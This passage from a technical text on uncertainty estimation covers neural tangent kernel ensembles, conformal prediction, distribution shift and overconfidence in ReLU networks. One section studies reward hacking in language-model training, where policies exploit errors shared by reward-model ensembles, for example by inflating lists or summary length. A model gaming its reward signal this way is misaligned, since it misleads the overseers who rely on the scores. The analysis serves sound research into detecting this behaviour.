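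### The spread of very wide networks

In the kernel regime, we can calculate the disagreement. A very wide network trained until its errors vanish outputs f₀(x) + kₓᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀), where f₀ is its starting function and k is the NTK. Rearranging gives

kₓᵀK⁻¹y + [ f₀(x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹f₀ ].

The first part is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from the bracket. The bracket is the starting function's value at x minus kernel regression's prediction of that value from the function's values at the training inputs. It is zero at a training input and equals f₀(x) at an input unrelated to the data. The usual reading is therefore right about the rough pattern of disagreement.

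The size of the disagreement, however, depends on the starting functions. The label shift of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues cancels each network's starting function, f₀. If every member of an infinitely wide ensemble used it, they would all predict kₓᵀK⁻¹y at every input x, so their disagreement would be zero everywhere, even though the data and the average prediction would be unchanged.

The spread might still be the posterior of some Gaussian process. The starting functions are draws from a Gaussian process with Neal's kernel, written c here. The variance of the bracket is then

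c(x, x) − 2kₓᵀK⁻¹cₓ + kₓᵀK⁻¹CK⁻¹kₓ,

where cₓ and C are the counterparts of kₓ and K. If c were a multiple of k, this would reduce to the same multiple of the posterior variance k(x, x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ. But the NTK is Neal's kernel plus a contribution from training the earlier layers, and the two are not usually proportional. Lee and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the spread therefore has no interpretation as a Gaussian process posterior in general.

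For example, suppose an ensemble of very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer is trained on a single noise-free measurement. Inputs have length 1, and the networks are scaled so that their outputs at initialization have standard deviation 1. At an input 60 degrees from the measured one, the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.81, compared with posterior standard deviations of 1.25 under the NTK and 0.79 under Neal's kernel.

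### Adding a fixed random function

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, correct the mismatch by adding the missing variance to each member. They draw a second set of random starting weights, set those of the last layer to zero, and call the result θ*. Each member then outputs its usual value plus

δ(x) = g(x)·θ*,

where g(x) is the gradient at the member's own starting weights. Training never changes δ. The gradients of the last layer account for exactly Neal's kernel, so in the wide limit δ has the rest of the NTK as its covariance. The starting function and δ together have covariance k. Putting k in place of c in the formula above leaves k(x, x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ, the exact NTK posterior variance for noise-free data.

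The correction adds almost no computation and does not change the average prediction of an infinite ensemble. He and colleagues prove that it never reduces the spread of predictions, and that an ordinary ensemble's spread is never smaller than that of the posterior under Neal's kernel. They also tested the correction on 20 data points in two clusters, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The corrected ensemble closely matched the calculated posterior, while the ordinary one was overconfident away from the data.

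Training on noisy labels requires a further change, because otherwise every member fits the noise exactly and they all agree at the training inputs, however unreliable the labels are. To prevent this, He and colleagues add independent noise of variance σ² to each member's copy of the labels and penalise movement away from the starting weights. In the wide limit, each trained member is then a draw from the NTK posterior with noise variance σ².

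Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues calculate the posterior variance without random draws. They train one extra network for each of the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, using the eigenvector's entries as labels. If aⱼ is the eigenvalue and pⱼ(x) the resulting prediction, then

s²(x) ≤ k(x, x) − Σ aⱼpⱼ(x)².

Leaving out the eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues can only make the error bar wider. Five such networks reproduced the posterior well, but only on a one-dimensional toy problem. The single-network score of Zanger and colleagues approximates the spread of an ensemble with He's correction rather than that of an ordinary ensemble.

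An ensemble corrected in this way estimates s(x) for a kernel that an engineer can fix in advance. A confidence band would still need β, and therefore B. The correction also relies on the kernel regime. In He and colleagues' tests, the correction greatly reduced confident errors on unfamiliar symbols for networks trained on handwritten digits, but made no clear difference to such errors in the test on CIFAR-10 images.

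### Many small models and one large one

In infinitely wide networks only the starting function varies between members. In finite networks the kernel varies too. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, isolate this second source of disagreement with random-feature models,

h(x) = (1/√D) Σ θᵢφ(ωᵢ, x).

The D numbers or vectors ωᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights θᵢ, starting from zero. There are more features than training examples, so each model fits the labels exactly, and gradient descent finds the smallest weights that do so. As D grows, the model approaches kernel regression without noise,

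h∞(x) = kₓᵀK⁻¹y,

where k(x, z) is the average of φ(ω, x)φ(ω, z) over ω.

Their theorem states that an infinite ensemble of such models, all with the same finite D, also predicts exactly h∞(x). In one illustration with six data points, they could see no difference between the average of 10,000 models and h∞. The variance within the ensemble is therefore

E[ (h(x) − h∞(x))² ],

the expected squared change in a member's prediction if we made it infinitely wide. Dern and colleagues conclude that this is not, in general, a Bayesian or frequentist measure of uncertainty.

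Splitting a member's error shows what is missing:

h(x) − f(x) = [ h(x) − h∞(x) ] + [ h∞(x) − f(x) ].

Disagreement among the members measures only the first bracket, because the second is the same for every member. The second bracket is the error of kernel regression on the available data. When there is no noise, the confidence bound limits the size of this error to B·s(x).

Earlier analyses missed the difference because they assumed that the features are jointly normal. Under that assumption the variance is

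s²(x) · ‖h∞‖² / (D − n − 1),

where s²(x) is the noise-free posterior variance. The ensemble's error bars then have the same shape as those of a Gaussian process, although their size is still a problem. The bound's allowance for bias is at least ‖h∞‖·s(x), because f has at least the norm of h∞. With six data points and 200 features, the ensemble's standard deviation is 7% of that. With 2,000 features it is 2%, although there are no new data.

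For real features, even the shape of the ensemble's variance as a function of x can differ from that of the Gaussian process posterior. If a feature's values are jointly normal, the error in the best linear prediction of its value at x from its values at the training inputs is independent of those values. But a ReLU feature of p input numbers depends on only p random numbers, so its values at the training inputs can determine its value everywhere else. The ensemble's variance then has an extra factor that changes with x. In a simulation with six data points and 200 ReLU features, the ensemble's spread differed substantially from the Gaussian process posterior.

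This dependence also means that the theorem's stated conditions don't guarantee exact equality. Suppose there is one training input, with label 1, and one new input. Each feature's values at the training input and the new input are either 0.71 and 1.41 or 1.22 and −0.82, with equal probability. The kernel between the two inputs is zero, so h∞ predicts 0 at the new one. Models with two features predict 2, 0 or −0.67 there, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which average 0.33. With 200 features, the average is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.07. For wide models, the variance is therefore very nearly the squared gap to h∞.

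The theorem does not cover networks that learn features, because their infinitely wide limit need not be a kernel method. The available evidence for them is experimental. Dern and colleagues trained networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices, and ensembles had about the same error as single networks with the same total number of weights.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with single larger networks image by image. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the correct answer. An ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions, so the members' disagreement about an image equals the improvement from averaging their predictions for it. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks performed almost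 the same as one network four times as wide, and the two gave their largest improvements on mostly the same images.

This fits the theorem but doesn't rule out the usual reading, because more data might help on the same difficult images. A second result is more direct evidence against that reading. Disagreement was higher on images from other sources, as the usual reading predicts, but the difference almost vanished when Abe and colleagues compared images on which individual ensemble members were equally uncertain.

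### Ensembles as an empirical baseline

Ensembles can still work well in practice. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls them the "de facto gold standard" because they have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy and calibration. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also treats them as a strong baseline, but notes that their uncertainty comes from random initialization. Ensembles also did well in Wilson and colleagues' 2025 experiments, though they took a lot of compute to train.

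Abe and colleagues confirm that part of this success comes from better predictions. The 2026 review adds that the advantage of ensembles narrows once each member is properly calibrated. An engineer who can train five networks has good reason to use an ensemble, but still needs to measure its calibration on held-out data, because disagreement among the members doesn't guarantee good calibration.

How uncertainty methods rank also depends on the test. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, on images that many people had labelled. The spread of human labels approximates the best possible prediction, so it can be used to estimate how much worse each model's prediction was. Most epistemic scores are supposed to estimate this reducible error. Ranking the methods by how well they identified it gave a very different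 order from ranking them by how well they detected unfamiliar images or chose new training examples. Some methods came near the top on one test and near the bottom on another. Success at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that a score measures reducible error.

### Reward models that err together

Developers often train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then adjust a language model to produce answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this can favour answers the reward model overrates, even if its scores are accurate on average. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different answers.

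Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A large reward model labelled the data in place of human judges, for ensembles of five smaller reward models. The members shared a pretrained network and differed only in the random initialization of the output layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

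They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. All three rules improved true quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. As the number of answers grew, true quality did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when labels were noisy. When they instead trained the language model against the scores, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

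In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preference data. The resulting 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on data similar to their training data, but two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time.

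For summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. A separate language model's judgments also favored the ensembles, but they showed more cases where further training made the answers worse.

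Some errors survived even when the ensemble members had different pretraining. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. The ensemble members all rewarded these changes, so disagreement between them did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

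Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the problem with a simple model. Each of J reward models makes an error c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and the uⱼ are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u).

Adding members removes the individual errors but not c, the error that all members share, and c does not affect their disagreement. In Dern and colleagues' setting, c is h∞(x) − f(x). Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the scores alone can recover c, because raising an answer's true quality and lowering every model's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged.

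If the error in the ensemble's average score is normal with variance v, picking the highest-scoring of K answers overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, apart from any offset shared by all the answers. For example, if each model's error has variance 1, half of it shared by all the models, and K = 512, the bound is 3.5 for one model, 2.7 for five and 2.5 for infinitely many.

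The errors of ensemble members can overlap substantially. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, averaging four reward models reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent models would. In another, five reward models were used to choose among 32 answers from a small language model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Using their average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the candidates. This was 2.8 percentage points better than using single reward models, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Penalising disagreement among the models raised accuracy to 10.8%, a difference well within the noise.

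*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training against an ensemble. It proves that, with n reward models, the result converges at a rate of 1/√n to what we would get by optimising their average score. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble only brings the language model closer to the biased target.

Finding a shared error therefore takes outside evidence, such as answers known to be correct. Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee that uses two separate measures of quality, under assumptions about how the measures' errors are related. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was too loose to rule anything out in their mathematics test. They estimate a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs.

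## Conformal prediction: coverage without a prior

Conformal prediction sets the width of a model's error bars by checking the model on held-out examples with known answers. It needs no prior or norm bound B, and it works with any trained network. It guarantees coverage of the next outcome, but only on average over inputs.

### Split conformal prediction

The user starts with a trained model and n labelled examples that played no part in training it, called the calibration set. The user also chooses a score S(x, y), which should be large when the outcome y disagrees with the model's prediction at x. If the model predicts a number μ(x), the simplest score is |y − μ(x)|. The method then has three steps:

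1. Compute the scores of the n calibration examples.
2. Sort them and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new input x, return every outcome y with S(x, y) ≤ q.

With the simplest score, this gives the interval μ(x) ± q.

The proof requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Random draws from one population satisfy this. The model and the score function don't depend on any of these examples, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains the true outcome exactly when that rank is at most k. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise the coverage.

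With 999 calibration scores and a 90% target, k is 900, and coverage is exactly 90% if there are no ties. This coverage doesn't depend on the number of weights in the network or the quality of its predictions, but a poor model has larger scores, which increase q and widen the intervals. With fewer than nine calibration examples at the same target, k exceeds n, and the prediction set has to include every possible outcome.

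The 90% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and new examples, but a user has only one calibration set. For independent examples without tied scores, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution, here with variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 999 scores, the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, and about one calibration set in seven gives coverage below 89%. A user who sets the threshold at the 922nd smallest score instead of the 900th can be 99% confident that coverage on future data is at least 90%.

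Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) showed that the split method automatically has this protection against unlucky calibration sets. Full conformal prediction, which uses the same examples for training and calibration, doesn't have it in general. The textbook constructs an artificial score for which nearly one dataset in ten leads to zero coverage, although average coverage is still 90%.

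### Correcting existing error bars

Intervals of constant width make no use of the error bars that a Gaussian process or a network already provides. If s(x) is the model's own standard deviation, the user can choose the score |y − μ(x)|/s(x), which gives the interval

μ(x) ± q·s(x).

The factor q replaces the multiplier β, but it is computed from held-out errors instead of a norm bound. The same method works for last-layer approximations and deep ensembles. For a network that predicts a lower and an upper quantile, conformalized quantile regression moves both ends of the interval outwards by q, or inwards if q is negative.

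For a Gaussian process, √(s²(x) + σ²) is a better divisor than s(x), because the next outcome includes noise. In the earlier example with a million labels and 4,096 evenly spread features, s was about 0.0064 and σ was 0.1. If f is exactly linear in the features and the noise is normal, q is about 1.64 and the 90% interval is about ±0.165. The theorem's band, which covers f at every input at once, had a half-width of at least 1.7.

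Like the recalibration of weather and molecular models described earlier, conformal correction adjusts the overall scale of the error bars but not their relative widths across inputs. It corrects, on average, the overconfidence from fitting a kernel to the training labels, but the intervals remain narrow where the members of an ensemble agree on a wrong answer.

### What the average can hide

Coverage can average 90% and still be poor on a minority of inputs, for instance 95% on nine tenths of them and 45% on the rest. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's intervals could have 95% coverage across all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for everyone else.

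The average still limits how bad coverage can be. If outcomes fall outside the intervals 10% of the time on average, the miss rate can't exceed 50% on more than a fifth of the inputs. Colombo (2026) points out in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that, in general, at most a share δ of inputs can have coverage below 1 − α/δ, where α is the average miss rate.

Colombo also gives a bound that improves when coverage varies little from input to input. If v is the variance of coverage across inputs, at most a share δ of them can have coverage below

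1 − α − √( v(1 − δ)/δ ).

With a 95% target, Colombo's estimates of v on four datasets lie between 0.007 and 0.015. At v = 0.01, at most a tenth of the inputs have coverage below 65%. But each estimate of local coverage averages over only about ln n neighbouring examples in a set of n, or six in a set of 1,000. With six neighbours, sampling noise alone would produce a variance of about 0.008 even if coverage were 95% everywhere. Averaging over neighbours could also hide a small pocket of inputs with poor coverage.

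### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at each input without assumptions about the data. The textbook gives a short proof. Suppose a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at every input for any distribution of the data, and suppose inputs vary continuously, so no exact value comes up twice. Let x be any input and y any outcome, however implausible.

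We can change the distribution slightly so that an example is exactly (x, y) with a small probability ε and otherwise comes from the original distribution. Under the changed distribution, the outcome at x is always y, so the method's set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. The chance that the added example appears among n observations is at most nε, and when it doesn't appear, the data follow the original distribution. Under the original distribution, the set at x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, this probability is at least 1 − α.

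This holds for every y, so the set has infinite expected length. A method that ignores the data and returns the set of all possible outcomes with probability 1 − α, and the empty set otherwise, does just as well. The proof resembles the hidden-spike argument against adaptive confidence bands, but the conclusion is stronger because nothing limits the spike. The conclusion also applies to every continuous distribution of inputs, so a method can't give narrow intervals on well-behaved data and wide ones only on difficult data.

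Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A simple way to meet it is to raise the average coverage to 1 − αδ. This works because a group of share δ with a miss rate above α would by itself push the overall miss rate above αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means using 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. They prove that no method can meet the requirement with substantially shorter intervals on average.

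How much the interval widens depends on how large the rare errors are. For normally distributed errors, going from 95% to 99.5% coverage widens it only from ±1.96 to ±2.81 standard deviations. It can widen far more for a network that occasionally makes huge errors. Small groups also require a lot of data. With δ = 0.001, the calibration set must contain at least 19,999 examples for the interval to be finite.

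Restricting the groups to simple shapes helps only when the shapes are simple relative to the amount of data. Barber and colleagues measure the variety of a family of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. Balls in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of data points, requiring coverage in every large enough ball is as hard as requiring it in every group of that size, at least when the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, so this applies to any dataset of 75,000 such images or fewer.

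It is much easier to guarantee coverage for each group in a short list chosen in advance. The user computes a separate threshold from the calibration examples in each group, and the rank argument applies within each one. Each threshold is then based on a smaller sample, so coverage varies more. With 50 examples in a group, the standard deviation of its coverage is about 4 percentage points.

### Comparison with the kernel theorem

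Most of the kernel theorem's premises have no counterpart in split conformal prediction:

| | Kernel confidence band | Split conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Kernel fixed before anyone sees the labels | Model and score fixed before anyone sees the calibration labels |
| True function | In the kernel's RKHS | No condition |
| Norm | At most a known B | No condition |
| Noise | Mean zero given the past, known scale R | No condition |
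| Inputs | Any, even if chosen using earlier results | Calibration and new examples exchangeable |
| Usefulness | Log-determinant and B small enough | Threshold q small enough |
| Covered quantity | f(x) | The next outcome |
| Coverage | At all inputs at once | On average over inputs |

Conformal prediction does not need the conditions that are hardest to check for a network, especially the norm bound. It requires exchangeability instead, which is easier to arrange because a developer can draw the calibration examples at random from the inputs the system currently receives. But exchangeability fails once an optimiser or an attacker chooses the input, whereas a uniform band would still hold.

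The norm bound is also what lets the kernel theorem escape the impossibility result, because it rules out arbitrarily tall or narrow spikes.

Because a conformal interval has to allow for noise in the next outcome, it can't shrink to zero however much data the user collects. One might hope for a version that covers only the mean outcome at x and does shrink. The textbook rules this out for continuous inputs, even if the mean only has to be covered on average. When outcomes lie between a and b and their variance at each input is at least v, the expected width is at least

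2(1 − α) · v/(b − a).

Suppose the outcome is whether a patient has a disease, recorded as 0 or 1, and every patient's risk is between 10% and 90%. The outcome's variance is then at least 0.09, and a 90% interval for the risk has an expected width of at least 0.16, even with a billion patients. Without assumptions, we can't distinguish a population where everyone has a 50% risk from one where each patient's risk is either 0% or 100% and similar patients differ unpredictably. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) similarly finds that the median outcome is as hard to cover as the next outcome itself. Separating epistemic uncertainty from noise therefore requires an assumption about how the mean outcome varies, such as a norm bound.

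### Choosing which reweightings to protect

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a middle ground between average coverage and coverage at each input. They start from the fact that coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input if and only if

E[ w(X) · ( 1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α) ) ] = 0 for every function w,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Each non-negative w describes a reweighted population in which inputs near x are more or less common in proportion to w(x). If w is constant, the condition is ordinary average coverage. If w is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it is coverage within that group. A user can therefore choose a class of functions w and ask for coverage only over that class.

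The method replaces the single threshold q with a function g(x) from the same class. It fits g to the scores by quantile regression, which charges 1 − α for each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and α for each unit by which it falls short. At the best fit, changing g slightly in the direction of any w in the class can't reduce the total charge. Apart from scores exactly on the threshold, this means that

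Σ w(Xᵢ) · ( 1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α) ) = 0.

The fit includes the new example with a trial outcome y, and the prediction set keeps y if its score is at most the fitted threshold. Because the fit treats all n + 1 examples alike, the equation for the sum implies the coverage condition for the new example when the examples are exchangeable.

For a finite list of groups, which may overlap, coverage in each group is at least 1 − α. If the scores vary continuously, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population. With α = 0.1, 999 calibration examples and five groups, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has coverage between 90% and 95%.

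The class of reweightings can also be an RKHS. A function from such a rich class could pass through every score, including that of any trial outcome, and the prediction set would then contain everything. Gibbs and colleagues prevent this with a penalty λ‖g‖², which has a cost in coverage. Under the reweighting w, coverage may fall short of 1 − α by

2λ⟨g, w⟩ / E[w(X)],

where ⟨g, w⟩ is the inner product in the RKHS. To examine coverage near a particular input x, take w = k(·, x). The inner product is then simply g(x), so the shortfall is 2λg(x) divided by the average similarity between x and the data. Coverage is too low where g needed to rise because errors are large, but the penalty held it back.

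In this method the kernel describes which subgroups have protection, and the guarantee doesn't involve the true function f. The relevant norms are those of g, which the user computes, and w, which the user chooses, so nobody has to guess B. But the protection weakens as the subgroups get narrower, in line with the impossibility result. With 20 independent standard normal inputs and the squared-exponential kernel, the average similarity between the central point and the data is about 0.001, so the shortfall there is about a thousand times 2λg(x).

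Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on predictions of violent crime rates in American communities, with 650 calibration examples and a 90% target. They required the method to meet that target when communities were weighted by the shares of four racial groups, and used a kernel over all the features together, including age, income and unemployment. The method reached the target under all four weightings, while ordinary split conformal prediction reached it only on average. The shortfall formula also estimated low coverage in communities with older populations. The proof that such estimates are accurate requires further conditions on the scores and a λ fixed in advance, but here they chose λ by cross-validation on the calibration data.

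An earlier method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives kernel-weighted coverage around one chosen point, but the user has to recompute the whole band for every new point. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends reweighting to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the input, such as older patients who turn out to have a disease. Computation has been an obstacle to using RKHS classes, and *SpeedCP* (2025) offers a faster algorithm for them.

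### Answer sets for language models

For multiple-choice questions, the score can be minus the probability that the language model assigns to an option. If the 900th smallest of 999 scores is −0.07, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.07. For a new question whose options have probabilities 0.62, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.05, the set contains the first three.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested such sets on eight small language models. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, average coverage was 90.2% against a 90% target. Coverage fell to 63.9% when the models ran at a different temperature (which controls how spread out the probabilities are) or numerical precision than during calibration, because the scores were no longer exchangeable. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal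 Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reweights the calibration examples to address changes in the questions themselves.

A stronger model has the same coverage guarantee but smaller prediction sets. If a model's first choice is right on 97% of questions, a 90% target leaves some sets empty.

A developer can use these sets to let the model answer only when the set contains a single option, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to those questions separately. Suppose half of the sets contain one option, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half contain every option. Overall coverage is 90%, yet the model is wrong on 20% of the questions it answers. A developer who wants a limit on that error rate has to calibrate for it directly.

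Open-ended answers have no short list of options. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed splitting an answer into separate claims, giving each a confidence score and deleting those with low confidence. For each calibration answer, someone checks the claims and records the highest confidence of any false one. Let q be the k-th smallest of these numbers, with k as before. In a new answer, the method keeps only the claims with confidence above q. These are all true exactly when the highest confidence of any false claim is at most q, which has probability at least 1 − α by the rank argument.

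The share of claims the filter removes depends on how well the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones. Suppose every answer contains ten claims and each is false with probability 10%, independently of the others. Only 35% of the unfiltered answers would be entirely correct. If every false claim had a lower score than every true one, the filter could raise that to 90% by removing no more than about a tenth of the claims. If the scores were uninformative, it would have to remove about nine tenths. The guarantee holds in both cases, and even an empty answer counts as correct.

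Like the intervals, a filter may work on average but do badly on particular topics. Later in 2024, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès applied their reweighting method to claim filtering, so that the promised rate also holds across a chosen class of prompts. They also let that rate vary by prompt, which weakens the guarantee on difficult questions but keeps more of the answer.

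## Failures under distribution shift

Calibration and average coverage are defined for a particular distribution of inputs and outcomes, so neither is guaranteed to hold on data from a different distribution. The kernel band requires no assumption about the distribution of future inputs, so it can still hold under some shifts.

### New inputs and a changed relation

The distribution of the training data factors into p(x)·p(y|x), where p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y|x) describes how outcomes vary for a given input. Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x). For example, a hospital might develop a system using retinal scans of mostly young patients and then use it on older ones. If a given scan indicates the same risk of disease at any age, only p(x) has changed. But if a new treatment prevents the disease in half of the patients with early damage, a scan showing that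 damage now indicates a lower risk, so p(y|x) has changed.

The kernel band remains valid under covariate shift if its premises hold, because it covers f at every input simultaneously. With the squared-exponential kernel, it also widens away from the data, as in the earlier example with a single measurement.

This protection depends on B, which must bound the norm of f over every region where inputs may fall. A value of B that gives sensible bands on familiar inputs may be far too small elsewhere. The multiplier of 2 in the SafeOpt simulations probably failed this way.

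If the relation between inputs and outputs changes from f to a different function g, the band around f can miss g anywhere, even at an input with a hundred old measurements. If we also assume that the norm of g − f is at most D and that k(x, x) = 1, then g and f differ by at most D at any input, so widening the band by D on each side restores coverage. More old data does not reduce this extra width.

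Another option is to treat time as an additional input. With the kernel exp(−t²/2) for measurements t units of time apart, the standard deviation at a measured input rises from 0.10 to 0.80 after one unit and to 1.00 after three. But B must then also bound how the function varies over time, including in the future. Old measurements can't establish D or this new B, and detecting a change in the relation requires new labels.

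It can be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, note that the training data define p(y|x) only where inputs occur. If a new scanner produces brighter images than any in the training set, the training data define no relation between such images and their labels, so there is nothing to compare the new relation with.

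### Confidence far from the data

ReLU networks behave very differently from the squared-exponential band. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the networks' confidence tends to 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost every direction.

Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number c. The ray cx can't return to a convex region once it has left, so it eventually stays in one region for good. From then on, the score of class k is

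c·(vₖ·x) + aₖ,

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and confidence depends on the exponential of its lead. If there are two classes and the lead is 0.5c, confidence is 62% at c = 1, 99.3% at c = 10 and 99.995% at c = 20.

The proof requires only that no two classes have the same vₖ in the final region, and a normally trained network is unlikely to violate this condition. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all the scores by a constant, doesn't help, because dividing by 2 only means that c has to be twice as large for the same confidence.

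Hein and colleagues contrast this with a network whose class scores are weighted sums of bumps exp(−γ|x − xᵢ|²) centred on the training inputs. Far away, all the bumps vanish, the scores become equal and every one of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Let A be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. Each probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training input satisfies

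r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln( A / ln(1 + Kε) ).

With ten classes, γ = ½ and A = 100, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% at distances above 3.7.

The ReLU theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. To see whether the problem still arises, Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of random noise images, typically by a factor of 8, until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident. They then clipped the pixels back to the valid range, and confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the images. The classifier was also 80% confident on average when shown house numbers, although none of its ten classes is a digit.

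One attempt to reduce this overconfidence also trained the network on noise images, searching around each one for the nearby image that produced the highest confidence and penalising confidence there. Average confidence fell from 100% to 11% on such worst-case noise and from 80% to 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy. Average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show different objects. The training therefore worked best on images that are easy to tell apart from the CIFAR-10 photographs. Multiplying the pixel values of noise images by a large enough factor, typically 45, still produced 99.9% confidence.

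### What a Bayesian last layer repairs

The variance of the score offers another way to lower confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a normal distribution on the last layer's weights, using the Laplace approximation. For two classes, averaging over these weights gives a confidence of approximately

logistic( |f(x)| / √(1 + (π/8)·s²(x)) ),

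where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), f(x) is the difference between the class scores and s(x) is its standard deviation. Along a ray, f and s both eventually grow in proportion to c, so the fraction approaches a constant instead of growing without limit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limiting confidence is at most

logistic( ‖w‖ / √(πa/8) ),

where w is the mean of the last-layer weights and a is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix.

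A limit on confidence far from the training data can be below 100% and still be too high. If the mean logit f and its standard deviation s grow at the same rate, confidence approaches 83%, and if f grows three times as fast, it approaches 99.2%. A larger prior variance lowers the limit but also makes the network less confident on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance by balancing performance on familiar images against confidence on noise images, so the low confidence they report far from the data comes partly from tuning.

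The proof covers only two classes, but they also tested classifiers with ten. The table gives the average confidence, where "far noise" means random images multiplied by 2,000:

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far noise | 98.7% | 17.4% |
| MNIST digits | MNIST digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
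| MNIST digits | Clothing | 66.3% | 56.0% |
| MNIST digits | Far noise | 100.0% | 99.9% |

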